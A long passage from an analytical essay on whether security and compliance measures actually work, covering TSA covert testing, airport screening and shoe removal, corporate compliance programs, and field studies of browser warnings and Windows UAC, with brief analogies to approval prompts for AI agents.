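In the other program, staff at each airport tested their own colleagues, and teams from headquarters repeated some of the same tests as a check. If the local tests were covert, the two sets of results should have been similar. GAO compared the results of about 15,600 tests over three six-month periods. The two sets were similar enough for checked baggage. At the checkpoints, screeners caught fewer threats in the headquarters tests than in the local tests in every period, and the gap was larger than TSA's limit for reliable results.

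Screeners passed every local test GAO's auditors watched but failed many of those run by headquarters. The auditors found some likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener said colleagues often recognized a test because officials always used the same bag.

TSA nevertheless reported the local results to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of how well screeners detect threats. An outside contractor had found the same inflation in 2015, when screeners at 40 airports did worse on its tests than on tests run by local staff. This comes close to compliance theater, since TSA kept reporting good results after it had reason to doubt them. In the agency's defense, it had set up the headquarters tests to check the local ones, and in October 2018 it told the budget office that it was reviewing the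 measure.

TSA was also slow to fix the weaknesses that the better tests found. From 2015, the independent testers submitted nine weaknesses to a new process for fixing them. Only three concerned checkpoints or checked baggage. By September 2018, TSA had closed one, two years after its submission, because the responsible office had changed a policy. The other eight had been open for four months to two and a half years, and three of them had gone four, five and seven months without anyone in charge. GAO found in June 2019 that the process had still not closed any of the nine through its own corrective steps. TSA said it had taken interim measures for some of them.

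Zenko argues that a test whose results an organization ignores can be far worse than no test. That seems right if the organization then cites the testing as proof of its diligence. But TSA did act on some findings. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reports that between 2015 and 2019 TSA used covert tests and reports of emerging threats to identify 62 risks that might call for new training, and changed its training in response to 56 of them.

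TSA also used covert tests to change checkpoint procedures. In early 2016, it analyzed the test results and found that X-ray operators had trouble judging certain kinds of objects. It then tried new procedures at numerous airports, including having passengers take electronics larger than a cell phone out of their bags. Screeners detected more threats in the trial, so TSA adopted the procedures nationwide. Schneier told Rahmanan that scanning laptops separately "doesn't make us any safer", yet this is one of the few checkpoint rules with a published claim of test evidence behind it. That evidence is limited because TSA introduced several changes together and keeps the detection rates secret, but anyone who calls the laptop rule theater still has to explain why the trial was wrong.

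TSA expanded its behavior detection program before it knew whether the program could work. The program employed more than 2,800 officers to watch passengers for signs of stress or deception, and cost about $878 million from 2007 to 2012. According to Roth, GAO reviewed more than 400 studies and concluded that these signs might not identify dangerous people.

After the 2019 audit, TSA reviewed its covert testing and concluded that neither the local nor the headquarters results were reliable enough for national analysis. In March 2020 it began a new program with specially trained teams and standardized test items. It also gave itself 60 days to find someone to take charge of each reported weakness. GAO now lists all nine of its recommendations as implemented.

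TSA's feedback improved, but no published figure shows that its screeners' performance improved. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) reported further weaknesses, again without numbers. Jeffrey Price, an aviation professor who defends the current system, told Rahmanan that people should not judge it only by old audits and asked for more recent testing.

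### Whether screening prevented hijackings

In January 1973, the US government began requiring airlines to screen all passengers and their bags. Hijackings of US airlines fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973. Screening probably wasn't the only cause, because the United States and Cuba agreed that February to prosecute or return hijackers, and Cuba had been their most common destination.

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) reviewed research on counter-terrorism for the Campbell Collaboration, which summarizes research on social policy. In *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, they report locating more than 20,000 studies of terrorism. Only seven evaluated a countermeasure with at least moderate rigor, and five of these dealt with airport screening. Most used an interrupted time series, which estimates the pattern of attacks before a change and checks whether the number afterwards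 departs from it.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention methods, reports the review's combined results. Screening was associated with about six fewer hijackings per time period, but also with about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, such as bombings, assassinations and hostage-takings. Both changes were statistically significant. Screening had no significant effect on all attacks combined.

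The figures suggest nearly complete displacement, but they are less reliable than they look. One of the five studies counted attacks by the month and the others by the quarter, so "six fewer per period" has no exact meaning. Four of the five used versions of the same chronology of terrorist incidents, so their results are not fully independent. Lum and colleagues describe their pooled figures as illustrative.

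The lack of a significant change in the total number of attacks doesn't show that the total stayed the same, particularly with data this noisy. The total also doesn't measure harm, since it can count the hijacking of a full airliner and a bombing that hurts nobody equally. Other events in the 1970s could also have increased bombings and assassinations, whether or not airports had metal detectors.

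Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, tested more directly whether metal detectors pushed terrorist groups toward other targets and weapons. They studied only groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived, since those groups had something to switch from. Some other kinds of attack increased, while others fell along with hijackings, which suggests that the groups were deterred more generally. This fits the wider research on crime, which finds that displacement happens sometimes and is rarely total.

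A later attack shows how displacement can happen within minutes. In June 2016, attackers tried to enter the terminal at Istanbul's Ataturk Airport and security screening turned them away, according to Turkish officials. *Does More Security at Airports Make Us Safer* (Buchanan, Daniel and Pearce, 2016) reports that they then came back with long-range weapons. People at the airport died even though screening had initially stopped the attackers.

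The five studies suggest that metal detectors reduced hijackings, though some of the benefit was lost to other kinds of attack, so it is hard to call the screening theater. But the studies compare airports that screened passengers with airports that mostly didn't, and they include no data from after 1996. They provide little evidence on whether any particular rule at a modern checkpoint adds protection.

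Other changes have also made hijacking harder. Schneier gives most of the credit for safer flights since 2001 to reinforced cockpit doors and to passengers who now know to fight back. Price thinks this gives passengers too much credit, because they may not realize that a hijacking is under way, and future attackers could have guns or explosives instead of knives. Locked doors and passengers who fight back are also little help once a bomb goes off, and the hijacking figures from 1973 are weak evidence either way about bombs.

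### How a leaky checkpoint can deter

A checkpoint that misses most weapons may still deter attackers, because they have to guess the odds of being caught and lose a great deal if they guess wrong.

Let *d* be the chance of getting caught, *G* what the attacker gains from a successful attack, and *F* what the attacker loses by getting caught. The attack is worth trying only if (1 − *d*)*G* is greater than *dF*. The checkpoint therefore deters anyone for whom

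*F*/*G* > (1 − *d*)/*d*.

At the 2017 catch rate of about 20%, the checkpoint deters people who would lose more than four times as much by getting caught as they would gain by succeeding. At the 2015 rate of three in 70, the loss would have to be more than about 22 times the gain. A passenger who would like to carry a pistol for convenience, and could go to prison for it, is easy to deter even at those odds, but a committed terrorist is much harder.

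However, terrorists often need more than one person to get through. If five people each carry a weapon and the checkpoint has a 20% chance of catching each one, it has a 67% chance of catching at least one and putting the whole plot at risk. At the 2015 rate, that chance is only about 20%. This assumes that the five attempts are independent, which they may not be if all five exploit the same blind spot.

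Deterrence depends on what attackers believe the catch rate is. This is the best argument for keeping test results secret, since the 2015 leak may have made an attack look easier. Secrecy also benefits an agency with bad results. Price points out that deterrence is hard to measure because nobody can count the attacks people decided against.

Roth, whose auditors had just got so many weapons through in tests, still wanted TSA to repair the checkpoints rather than abandon them. He told Congress that there was "no easy substitute for the checkpoint". Intelligence agencies had not known of 17 of the 19 hijackers on September 11, so someone still had to screen every passenger.

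### The end of shoe removal

For years, taking off one's shoes was the standard example of security theater. The rule goes back to December 22, 2001, when passengers and crew stopped Richard Reid as he tried to set off explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight to Miami. French police had questioned him briefly and let him board. TSA made ordinary passengers remove their shoes starting in 2006.

Critics had good reasons to doubt the shoe-removal rule. It addressed one hiding place that one attacker had already tried. It also left a large gap, because passengers in PreCheck, TSA's program for travelers it considers low-risk, could keep their shoes on. In the early 2010s, TSA sent some randomly chosen passengers through PreCheck lanes without assessing their risk, a practice Roth criticized. As late as November 2026, Schneier put shoe removal first in a list of measures that he said don't make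 anyone safer.

DHS ended the shoe-removal rule on July 8, 2025, under Secretary Kristi Noem. The department said the change would shorten lines and "increase hospitality for travelers", and that better technology and other layers of security would keep passengers just as safe. It did not say that the old rule had been theater. The change was popular, probably in part because people had complained for years that removing their shoes was pointless.

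Covert tests by the inspector general's office then found that some of TSA's full-body scanners couldn't screen shoes, according to a letter from Senator Tammy Duckworth. One Mile at a Time's *Senator Blasts Kristi Noem's "Reckless" TSA Shoe Policy, Demands Reversal* reproduces the letter, which cites Wall Street Journal reporting. The test report is classified, so this finding too is public only at second hand. The inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, considered it urgent enough to send Noem a "Seven-Day Letter", a rarely used form of warning, on August 26, 2025.

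CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes what happened next, drawing on Cuffari's correspondence. On September 18, DHS restricted a key finding to 13 people. They included three members of Congress and seven DHS employees, but nobody in TSA's leadership. TSA, which ran the scanners, therefore couldn't discuss the problem with the people who had found it. Cuffari's office issued its final report on November 1, and in December, February and March it asked for a response. Noem testified that DHS had carried out all the recommendations. On March 4, 2026, Cuffari wrote that his office had received no evidence of this and that the recommendations remained "open and unresolved".

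DHS and TSA dispute this account. In IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*, their spokespeople call the report misleading and say the agencies have taken all the recommended steps. They also cite more than 1,000 covert tests as evidence that the new policy has not made airports less safe. Those tests would be strong evidence if they included enough threats hidden in shoes, but DHS has not published the results.

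Duckworth's letter, dated April 3, after Noem had left office, demanded that TSA bring back shoe removal until it had fixed the problem and the inspector general had tested the fix. CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy* describes the letter as the first direct call from a lawmaker to reverse the policy. TSA doesn't appear to have restored the rule since, or to have published evidence that its scanners can now check shoes. *TSA weighs major change to frustrating airport security rule for some travelers* (Margolis, 2026) reported that in September the agency was considering relaxing another unpopular rule by letting passengers take full water bottles through some checkpoints.

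The covert tests show that some scanners have a blind spot, but they don't prove that shoe removal worked, because an X-ray operator might have missed the same bomb in a tray of shoes. According to the travel blog Live and Let's Fly, screening has never been failsafe, and the scanners' weakness doesn't mean that shoes must come off again. TSA could instead improve the scanners or test some shoes for traces of explosives.

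The critics were right that forcing everyone to remove their shoes was a clumsy response to one failed attack. But they overlooked that passengers could safely keep their shoes on only if something else at the checkpoint would find a bomb in a shoe. At some scanners, apparently nothing else would, so the shoe rule, however weak, was the only measure that covered that threat.

Before TSA dropped its shoe-removal rule in July 2025, it could have tested whether the rule helped screeners catch hidden devices. It could have sent testers through with the same devices in their shoes, some with shoes on and some with shoes off, and compared the catch rates. This would have taken a few hundred tests, and the agency runs thousands a year. It is still not publicly known whether the rule caught anything.

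## How paper compliance programs are told from working ones

A corporate compliance program is the set of rules, training, approvals, audits and hotlines a company uses to try to keep its employees within the law. It is harder to test than airport screening, where testers can hide a fake bomb in a bag and see whether a screener finds it. Prosecutors usually look at a compliance program only after an employee has committed a crime. They then have to judge whether the company had seriously tried to prevent it or had only assembled the paperwork. US prosecutors call a program that exists only on paper a "paper program".

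### Why companies adopt compliance programs

Under US federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the company had forbidden it. A compliance program can earn the company leniency from prosecutors deciding whether to bring charges or from the judge at sentencing, but it is not a defense.

Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a judge sentencing a company starts with a base fine, which often equals what the company gained from the crime, and a culpability score of 5. The score rises if, for example, senior managers took part, and falls if the company cooperated. At a score of 5, the guidelines recommend a fine of one to two times the base. An effective compliance program takes off three points, and at a score of 2 the recommended fine is 0.4 to 0.8 times the base. With a base fine of $10 million,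 the program would cut the range from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

In a 2022 review of the guidelines' first thirty years, the US Sentencing Commission found that only 11 of the 4,946 organizations sentenced since 1992 had received this reduction. Most of those organizations had no program at all, and a company with a convincing one may never reach sentencing, so the count doesn't show that nearly all programs are worthless.

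The larger reward comes when prosecutors decide whether to charge. In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a single policy for these decisions that covers the whole department except the Antitrust Division's leniency program, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Companies that report their own misconduct, cooperate fully and fix what went wrong may avoid charges or get much smaller penalties, according to the law firm AGG's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. A company can only report misconduct it knows about, so the policy gives it a reason to want controls that detect misconduct.

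The strength of that reason depends on how often the government prosecutes. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted 205 corporate enforcement cases that the Trump administration had dropped or reversed by late October 2026 (Jaeger, 2026, *Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases*). That same week, the head of the department's Criminal Division, Tysen Duva, was urging boards and executives to give compliance ample resources (Appel, 2026, *ECI-CW TPRM 2026*). A company that keeps a program only to impress prosecutors has less reason to pay for it when prosecutions are rare.

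Compliance programs matter to others besides prosecutors. Since the *Caremark* case of 1996, directors of companies incorporated in Delaware have risked personal liability if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting misconduct to the board. Customers, lenders and insurers also ask about compliance, and few of them can check much beyond the documents.

### What prosecutors ask for

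The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) is the guide its Criminal Division prosecutors use to judge a program. Its three main questions are whether the program is well designed, whether it has enough resources and power to function, and whether it works in practice.

Prosecutors judge a program's design by whether the company identified its own risks and scrutinized them most. They also ask whether "gatekeepers", the people with authority to approve or certify something, know what misconduct to look for and when to escalate a concern. They judge the program's resources and power by whether compliance staff can reach the board directly, whether management has refused their requests for money, and whether their objections ever stopped or changed a deal. They judge how the program works in practice by asking how the misconduct came to light, what caused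 it and what the company changed afterwards.

The guide's questions cover some of the five criteria for theater much better than others:

| Criterion | Evidence prosecutors ask for |
|---|---|
| Detection | How the company discovered the misconduct, and its record of catching other cases; whether it tests its hotline by following a report from start to finish |
| Effect | Whether training changed employees' behavior; whether compliance concerns led the company to stop or modify transactions |
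| Displacement | Whether business moves to personal phones or disappearing messages; whether the company rehires agents and consultants it had rejected |
| Feedback | Audit findings and who acted on them; warnings the company missed; an analysis of root causes; changes made as a result |
| Incentives | Bonuses withheld or taken back after misconduct; who sets the pay of compliance staff; how their budget and tools compare with those of the sales side |

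The questions about feedback and incentives are the most searching, partly because the answers are hard to fake. A company can write a policy quickly, but it can't easily invent a canceled deal or a vice president's lost bonus. The questions about effect are the weakest, because although prosecutors ask how a company measures its program's success, the company chooses the measure and doesn't have to compare the results with what would have happened without the program. The guide also has no passing score, and the Department of Justice describes the questions as "neither a checklist nor a formula". This makes them harder to game, but it also makes the outcome harder to predict.

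Under the guide, a single crime does not prove that a program failed, because no program can prevent every offense. Suppose a large company would have ten offenses in a decade without a program, and a good program prevents half of them. If offenses happen independently, the chance of at least one in the decade is still over 99%. Prosecutors therefore encounter good programs as well as bad ones, always after a failure, and rarely see the crimes that a program prevented.

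On December 3, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche supplemented the guide with a memo on AI, which the administration now calls "Super Intelligence". Prosecutors are to examine whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and did around an AI system, what warnings there were, and what the system did (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*). They are also to consider what the company let the system do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risks. The memo creates no new legal obligations, and unexpected behavior by an AI system is not in itself a crime.

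A log of approved prompts would supply only part of such an account. The memo also warns, as quoted in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), that "technical permissions and instructions to 'follow the law'" don't establish effectiveness by themselves. In the Department of Justice's announcement (2026), Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs its AI task force, asked companies to limit agents' authority, monitor their impact in real time and welcome independent testing. Of these, independent testing would best show whether an approval prompt works.

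Approvals may even be forged. In 2024 Nicole Argentieri, then head of the Criminal Division, gave "false approvals and documentation generated by AI" as an example of a scheme companies should guard against, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks*.

### The argument that form displaces function

Sociologists described paper programs before prosecutors had guidelines for them. In "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many offices and procedures because society regards them as proper. These bring legitimacy, and with it money and customers, whether or not they help with the work. When a procedure gets in the way, managers keep it on paper and let employees work as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Decoupling lasts only if nobody looks closely, so these organizations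 assume that everyone is acting in good faith and avoid inspecting results. A hospital, for instance, counts the patients it treats instead of those it cures.

A procedure that begins as a formality can come to guide real decisions. András Tilcsik (2010) studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a formal budgeting procedure largely for show. The agency had to hire people to run the procedure, and some of them believed in it. Over time, the agency's actual decisions moved closer to the procedure.

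Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) argued that outside scrutiny has made it harder for organizations to ignore their own rules, so a more common problem now is that people faithfully follow procedures that do little for their stated goals. Approval prompts can fail in either way. A developer who clicks "allow" without reading ignores the procedure, while one who carefully reads `python3 setup.py` follows it but still doesn't learn what the script will do. Closer supervision could correct the first problem, but the second requires a better prompt or a different safeguard.

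Michael Power's book *The Audit Society* (1997) explains how inspection can become a ceremony. Power was writing about Britain, where audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of government. Auditors can't watch all of an organization's work, so they check its system of controls instead, and the organization responds by producing documents for them to check. The audit reassures people by showing that a system exists, but it may reveal little about the quality of the work. When a scandal exposes poor work that audits missed, the usual remedy is more auditing. Power also warned of the opposite danger, that people would take audits so seriously that they reshaped their work around what the audits measured. Critics of security certificates make similar complaints.

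But audits can be made more reliable. In "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

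The experiment shows that audits of the same plants, by members of the same profession, can be nearly worthless or quite useful depending on who pays the auditor and whether anyone checks the auditor's work. Power's mechanism is real, but an organization can counteract it. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show which of them mattered most.

Lauren Edelman extended the argument to the courts. US law forbids discrimination at work but gives employers little guidance on how to comply. In a 1992 article, Edelman described how employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which personnel professionals promoted as the way to comply. Once these were common, judges began to accept them as signs of fair treatment. Edelman argued that the companies the law was supposed to regulate had therefore helped decide what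 it required.

"When Organizations Rule" (Edelman et al., 2011) tested the claim using 1,024 federal court decisions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the existence of such structures without examining whether they worked. In 1998 the Supreme Court also gave employers a defense against some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment. In practice, a policy and a grievance procedure became the standard way to show this.

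Edelman accepted that a symbolic structure could bring real change, because the staff of an equal-opportunity office may press for it from inside. A judge might defend deference because courts are poorly placed to evaluate a personnel department, but that is a reason to ask for outside evidence that a grievance procedure works rather than assume it does. Courts have the same difficulty when deciding whether a person who signed off on an automated decision really reviewed it.

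Kimberly Krawiec's "Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance" (2003) explains why a company might choose a program it knows is useless. Courts and regulators can see that a company has a code of conduct and a training course, but can't easily tell whether these prevent crime. The visible features are cheap to copy. If they reduce liability, even a company with no interest in preventing crime will buy them, and lawyers and consultants will be willing to sell them.

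Suppose a company faces a 10% chance of a $20 million fine, an expected cost of $2 million. If a compliance program cuts the fine by 60%, as in the sentencing example, the expected cost falls to $0.8 million. Any program that costs less than $1.2 million then pays for itself even if it prevents no crimes. The threat of punishment meant to deter the company is also 60% weaker, so society could end up worse off than if it gave no credit for compliance.

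There is a good argument against abolishing the credit, however. In a 1994 paper, the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen pointed out that a company that looks for crimes among its employees makes the government more likely to learn of them. If the company pays the full penalty regardless, it may be better off not looking. This is a reason to give credit for detecting and reporting crimes rather than for having a program, which is roughly what the 2026 enforcement policy does. The guide's questions about stopped deals and withheld bonuses also partly answer Krawiec's objection, because these actions are hard to fake, but only if prosecutors have the time and expertise to check.

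### Which measures changed outcomes

Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared compliance measures by their results in "Best Practices or Best Guesses?" (2006). They combined a survey of 708 private US workplaces with employers' federal filings on staff by race and sex, covering 1971 to 2002. They checked whether the shares of white women, black women and black men among a workplace's managers changed after it adopted a measure.

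Diversity training and performance reviews that graded managers on diversity did the least. Training had no clear benefit for any of the three groups. Mentoring and networking programs had modest effects that varied by group. The broadest gains followed measures that made someone responsible for the result, such as an affirmative action plan, a full-time diversity officer or a committee that reviewed progress. A committee raised the odds that members of these groups were managers by very roughly 10% to 30%, depending on the group. Training and mentoring also worked better where someone had this responsibility.

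The study was observational, so employers that set up a committee may already have cared more about diversity, or may have set it up when change was already under way. Comparing each workplace with its own past removes only the differences between workplaces that stay constant. Still, the study casts doubt on the most familiar measure, using an outcome that employers couldn't produce by filling in a form.

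Dobbin and Kalev (2019) later applied a similar method to measures against sexual harassment in 805 companies over 32 years. They reasoned that harassment drives women out of their jobs, so a measure that reduces it should leave a company with more women managers. The number of women managers tended to fall after companies introduced grievance procedures, one of the measures that courts had come to accept as compliance. This may be because complaining often brought retaliation, as earlier surveys had found. The number also fell after training that taught all employees which behavior was forbidden, but rose after training that taught managers to spot trouble and step in.

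Training sometimes works, but completion records don't show whether it did. Two courses with identical records can have opposite effects.

In "Why Compliance Programs Fail" (2018), Hui Chen and Eugene Soltes criticized how companies measure their compliance programs. Chen had advised the Justice Department's fraud prosecutors on how to evaluate such programs. The two found that many companies judge their training by the share of employees who complete it, which measures attendance. They also criticized companies for treating legal protection as evidence of effectiveness. An employee's signature under the code of conduct may help the company fire them later, but it doesn't show that they read or understood the code. Chen and Soltes wanted companies to tie each measure to the behavior it is meant to change. For example, a company that teaches its sales staff about improper gifts could check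 whether questionable expense claims fall among those who took the course and not among those still waiting for it.

Soltes (2020) contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies, posing as someone with misconduct to report. About one in five had an obstacle that would have made reporting harder, yet all of these companies could have told a prosecutor that they had a hotline. A dead phone line is easy to find and fix, so one that stays dead suggests that nobody at the company had tried calling it.

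### Morgan Stanley and Garth Peterson

Garth Peterson ran part of the investment bank Morgan Stanley's real estate business in China. In 2012 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to evade the bank's controls under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials. The Department of Justice's *Former Morgan Stanley Managing Director Pleads Guilty* describes his scheme and the bank's attempts to prevent such schemes.

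Between 2002 and 2008, the bank trained Peterson on the law seven times and reminded him to obey it at least 35 times. It also monitored transactions, audited employees at random and investigated new business partners. In 2006 Peterson nevertheless persuaded the bank to sell a stake in a Shanghai building, at a discount, to a company that he said belonged to a state-owned enterprise. It actually belonged to Peterson, a Chinese official and a Canadian lawyer, who made an immediate paper profit of more than $2.5 million.

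The official had steered business to Morgan Stanley's funds, according to the SEC (2012), the US securities regulator, so prosecutors might have argued that the scheme partly benefited the bank. The Department of Justice declined to take any action against the bank, citing its controls as well as its voluntary disclosure and cooperation. The lawyer Thomas Fox told Compliance Week that the department had never before declined to pursue a company whose employee had violated the law. Peterson, whom the bank had fired in 2008, got nine months in prison, according to Fox Business' *Ex-Morgan Stanley Exec Gets 9 Months for Bribery*.

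The training didn't stop Peterson, but one failure is little evidence of its effect on everyone else. In the same years the bank held 54 anti-corruption sessions for groups of staff in Asia, and nobody knows how many bribes these prevented. The sessions did make it hard for Peterson to claim that he didn't know the rules, which helped to place the blame on him. That seems fair, since he had lied to the bank repeatedly to get around its controls. But the count of 35 reminders would have been just as useful to the bank if nobody had read them.

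The case is weaker support for blaming a developer who approves a harmful agent action, because Peterson knew what he was hiding. The developer is more like the people at Morgan Stanley who agreed to the sale, since both relied on a description that left out the important part.

### Siemens

Siemens, the German engineering company, also had rules against bribery and an office to enforce them. In December 2008 it pleaded guilty in the United States to violating the same law's requirements on internal controls and accurate accounts. In its complaint, the SEC counted at least 4,283 bribes between 2001 and 2007, totaling about $1.4 billion. Some of the money came from "cash desks", where employees could collect up to a million euros at a time.

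Prosecutors would have quickly exposed this program by asking about its resources and power. According to the complaint, Siemens had more than 400,000 employees, but its compliance office had a part-time chief and at most six full-time lawyers until 2007. The office also had to defend the company against prosecution, which gave it a reason not to find too much wrongdoing.

The office did find evidence of possible crimes, but the company did not act on it. In November 2003, outside auditors noticed that employees had taken more than four million euros in cash to Nigeria. A company lawyer looked into it for one day, then warned of possible crimes in a report and recorded the employees' admission that this was not an isolated event. The chief financial officer saw the report, but the company disciplined nobody, investigated no further, and never sent the report to the audit committee.

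Siemens also had approval forms for payments. According to the Justice Department's charges, managers signed removable Post-it notes and stuck them to the forms. The payment went through with the required signatures, and anyone could later peel off the notes so that the file no longer showed who had approved the payment.

Siemens agreed to pay $800 million to US authorities, including $450 million in criminal fines, and paid about as much again in Germany. Its own criminal fine was about a third of the minimum under the sentencing guidelines, mostly because, after German police raided its offices in 2006, it cooperated, replaced nearly all of its top managers and hired hundreds of compliance staff. Its old compliance program did not reduce the fine. The Justice Department did not charge individuals until 2011, when it accused eight former executives and agents of bribery in Argentina.

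The two cases differ in more than their compliance programs. Morgan Stanley voluntarily reported one executive's scheme, while senior managers at Siemens had tolerated bribery for years and the company cooperated only after the raid. Prosecutors might have treated the two companies very differently even if their compliance offices had been equally good.

The approvals also failed for different reasons. A tamper-proof log with names and timestamps, like the kind AWS recommends for agents, would have solved the problem with the Post-it notes. It would not have helped at Morgan Stanley, because Peterson had lied about the buyer and the log would only have shown who approved the sale.

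## How software security measures are tested in the field

A software company can watch a safeguard while people use it, whereas prosecutors usually see a compliance program only after it has failed. A browser can count how often it displays a warning and how often people continue to the website anyway. It can also show different versions of the warning to different users at random. Password rules and staff training leave electronic records that allow similar tests. In these tests, some measures with a poor reputation did well, and some that auditors and insurers routinely ask for did badly.

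### Browser warnings in 2013

In the 2000s, laboratory experiments suggested that people ignore browser warnings. In one 2006 experiment, 15 of 22 volunteers quickly clicked through a warning without reading it. But volunteers may take more risks in a laboratory than at home. In a later experiment, more than 40% said the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

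Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), looked at ordinary browsing instead. They used automatic reports from Firefox and Chrome to count what people did after 25.4 million warnings over about two months. Malware warnings concern sites that may infect the computer, and phishing warnings concern sites that imitate others to steal passwords. An SSL warning means that the browser can't confirm it has a private connection to the real website. The share of warnings that people clicked through varied almost tenfold:

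| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The malware and phishing figures are more informative than an agent's approval rate. Both browsers used a Google list of dangerous sites that was almost never wrong, so nearly every click-through was a mistake. Firefox's malware warning therefore stopped about 93% of attempted visits to dangerous sites on the list.

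The SSL figures are harder to interpret. A badly configured website can trigger the same warning as an attack, and the browser usually can't distinguish the two, so many of the Chrome users who clicked through may have been right to do so. The Firefox figure is also less certain because it comes from only 10,976 warnings, all shown to users of pre-release versions.

Part of the 37-point gap between Chrome's and Firefox's clickthrough rates for SSL warnings came from differences in which warnings were counted. Chrome didn't let users bypass the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its rate left out cases where people would probably have been careful. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this could explain up to 15 points of the gap. Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. If someone turns back from one suspicious site and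 visits another nine times, they click through 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. An agent's "don't ask again" button can distort its approval rate in the same way.

Chrome users also showed signs of habituation. They clicked through 82% of warnings about untrusted issuers, the most common SSL error, but only 57% of those about expired certificates, and they dealt with the more common error faster. Of the people who clicked through any SSL warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds.

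Extra clicks deterred few people. Firefox required three clicks to get past an SSL warning, but about 85% of the people who reached the last step went ahead. Akhawe and Felt suggested that people decide once, when they see the warning, and that further clicks rarely change their decision.

Technical skill didn't seem to make users more likely to heed warnings. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Using Linux is only a rough sign of skill, and the pattern didn't hold for every warning. Still, the result gives little reason to expect developers to read an agent's prompts more carefully than other people.

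### What a redesign changed

Google then tried to fix Chrome's SSL warning. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie et al., 2015) describes a month-long experiment in which Chrome randomly assigned some users of its pre-release versions to different warnings. With the old warning, 30.9% of users turned back. Simpler wording raised this only to 32.1%. Combining the simpler wording with a new layout raised it to 58.3%.

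The new layout had a bright blue button for going back to safety, and users had to click "Advanced" to find the link to proceed. After Google released it to everyone in August 2014, the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so the improvement wasn't just a reaction to something new.

Users still didn't understand the danger. In a survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers: a hacker might read the email, or the computer might get malware. With the new wording, 49.2% chose correctly, up from 37.7% with the old wording but still about the rate expected from guessing. The researchers' main goal was to help people make informed decisions, and they said they had failed. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*,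 surveyed more than 6,000 people about real warnings and still described comprehension as an unsolved problem.

The redesigned warning changed what millions of people did, so it is hard to call it theater, though a critic could call it manipulative. Felt and colleagues couldn't tell how many of those people had avoided a real attack.

The same trick would work less well for agents. A browser can steer everyone away from a suspicious site because users usually lose little by turning back. Most of an agent's commands are harmless, so a prompt that steered everyone toward refusal would block useful work along with the dangerous commands. A bold "refuse" button makes sense only where the software already has good evidence that the user should refuse.

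### Prompts that changed the programs

A prompt can also protect people who never read it. Microsoft introduced User Account Control with Windows Vista, released to consumers in 2007. When a program requested administrator privileges, which would let it change the whole computer, Windows prompted the user for permission. People widely mocked the feature, and many found it annoying enough to turn off.

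Much of the software that set off these prompts didn't need administrator privileges, but developers had got used to having them. Microsoft's *User Account Control*, a post from 2008, reports that 775,312 programs produced prompts in the first months after Vista's release. By August 2008 the number had fallen 78%, to 168,149, as developers updated their software. The share of sessions with any prompt fell from 50% to 33%, according to OSNews' *Rethinking User Account Control*. David Cross, a Microsoft manager, told a security conference that year that annoying users was part of the plan, because it put pressure on software companies.

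Even if every user had clicked "allow" without reading, those programs would have become safer, because a program that runs with fewer privileges does less damage if an attacker takes it over. A test that measured only what users caught would have missed this benefit.

Microsoft's figures show that fewer programs asked for privileges, but they do not measure whether fewer computers were infected. The company was also defending an unpopular product. Prompts may have fallen partly because people had finished installing their software. The pressure did not work on everyone, since 40% of the prompts came from Windows itself.

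Part of Microsoft's solution was to show fewer prompts. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC) quick update*, Windows 7 by default no longer prompted people who changed ordinary Windows settings, and 75% of machines had a single account with full administrator privileges. The people answering the prompts could therefore usually allow anything.

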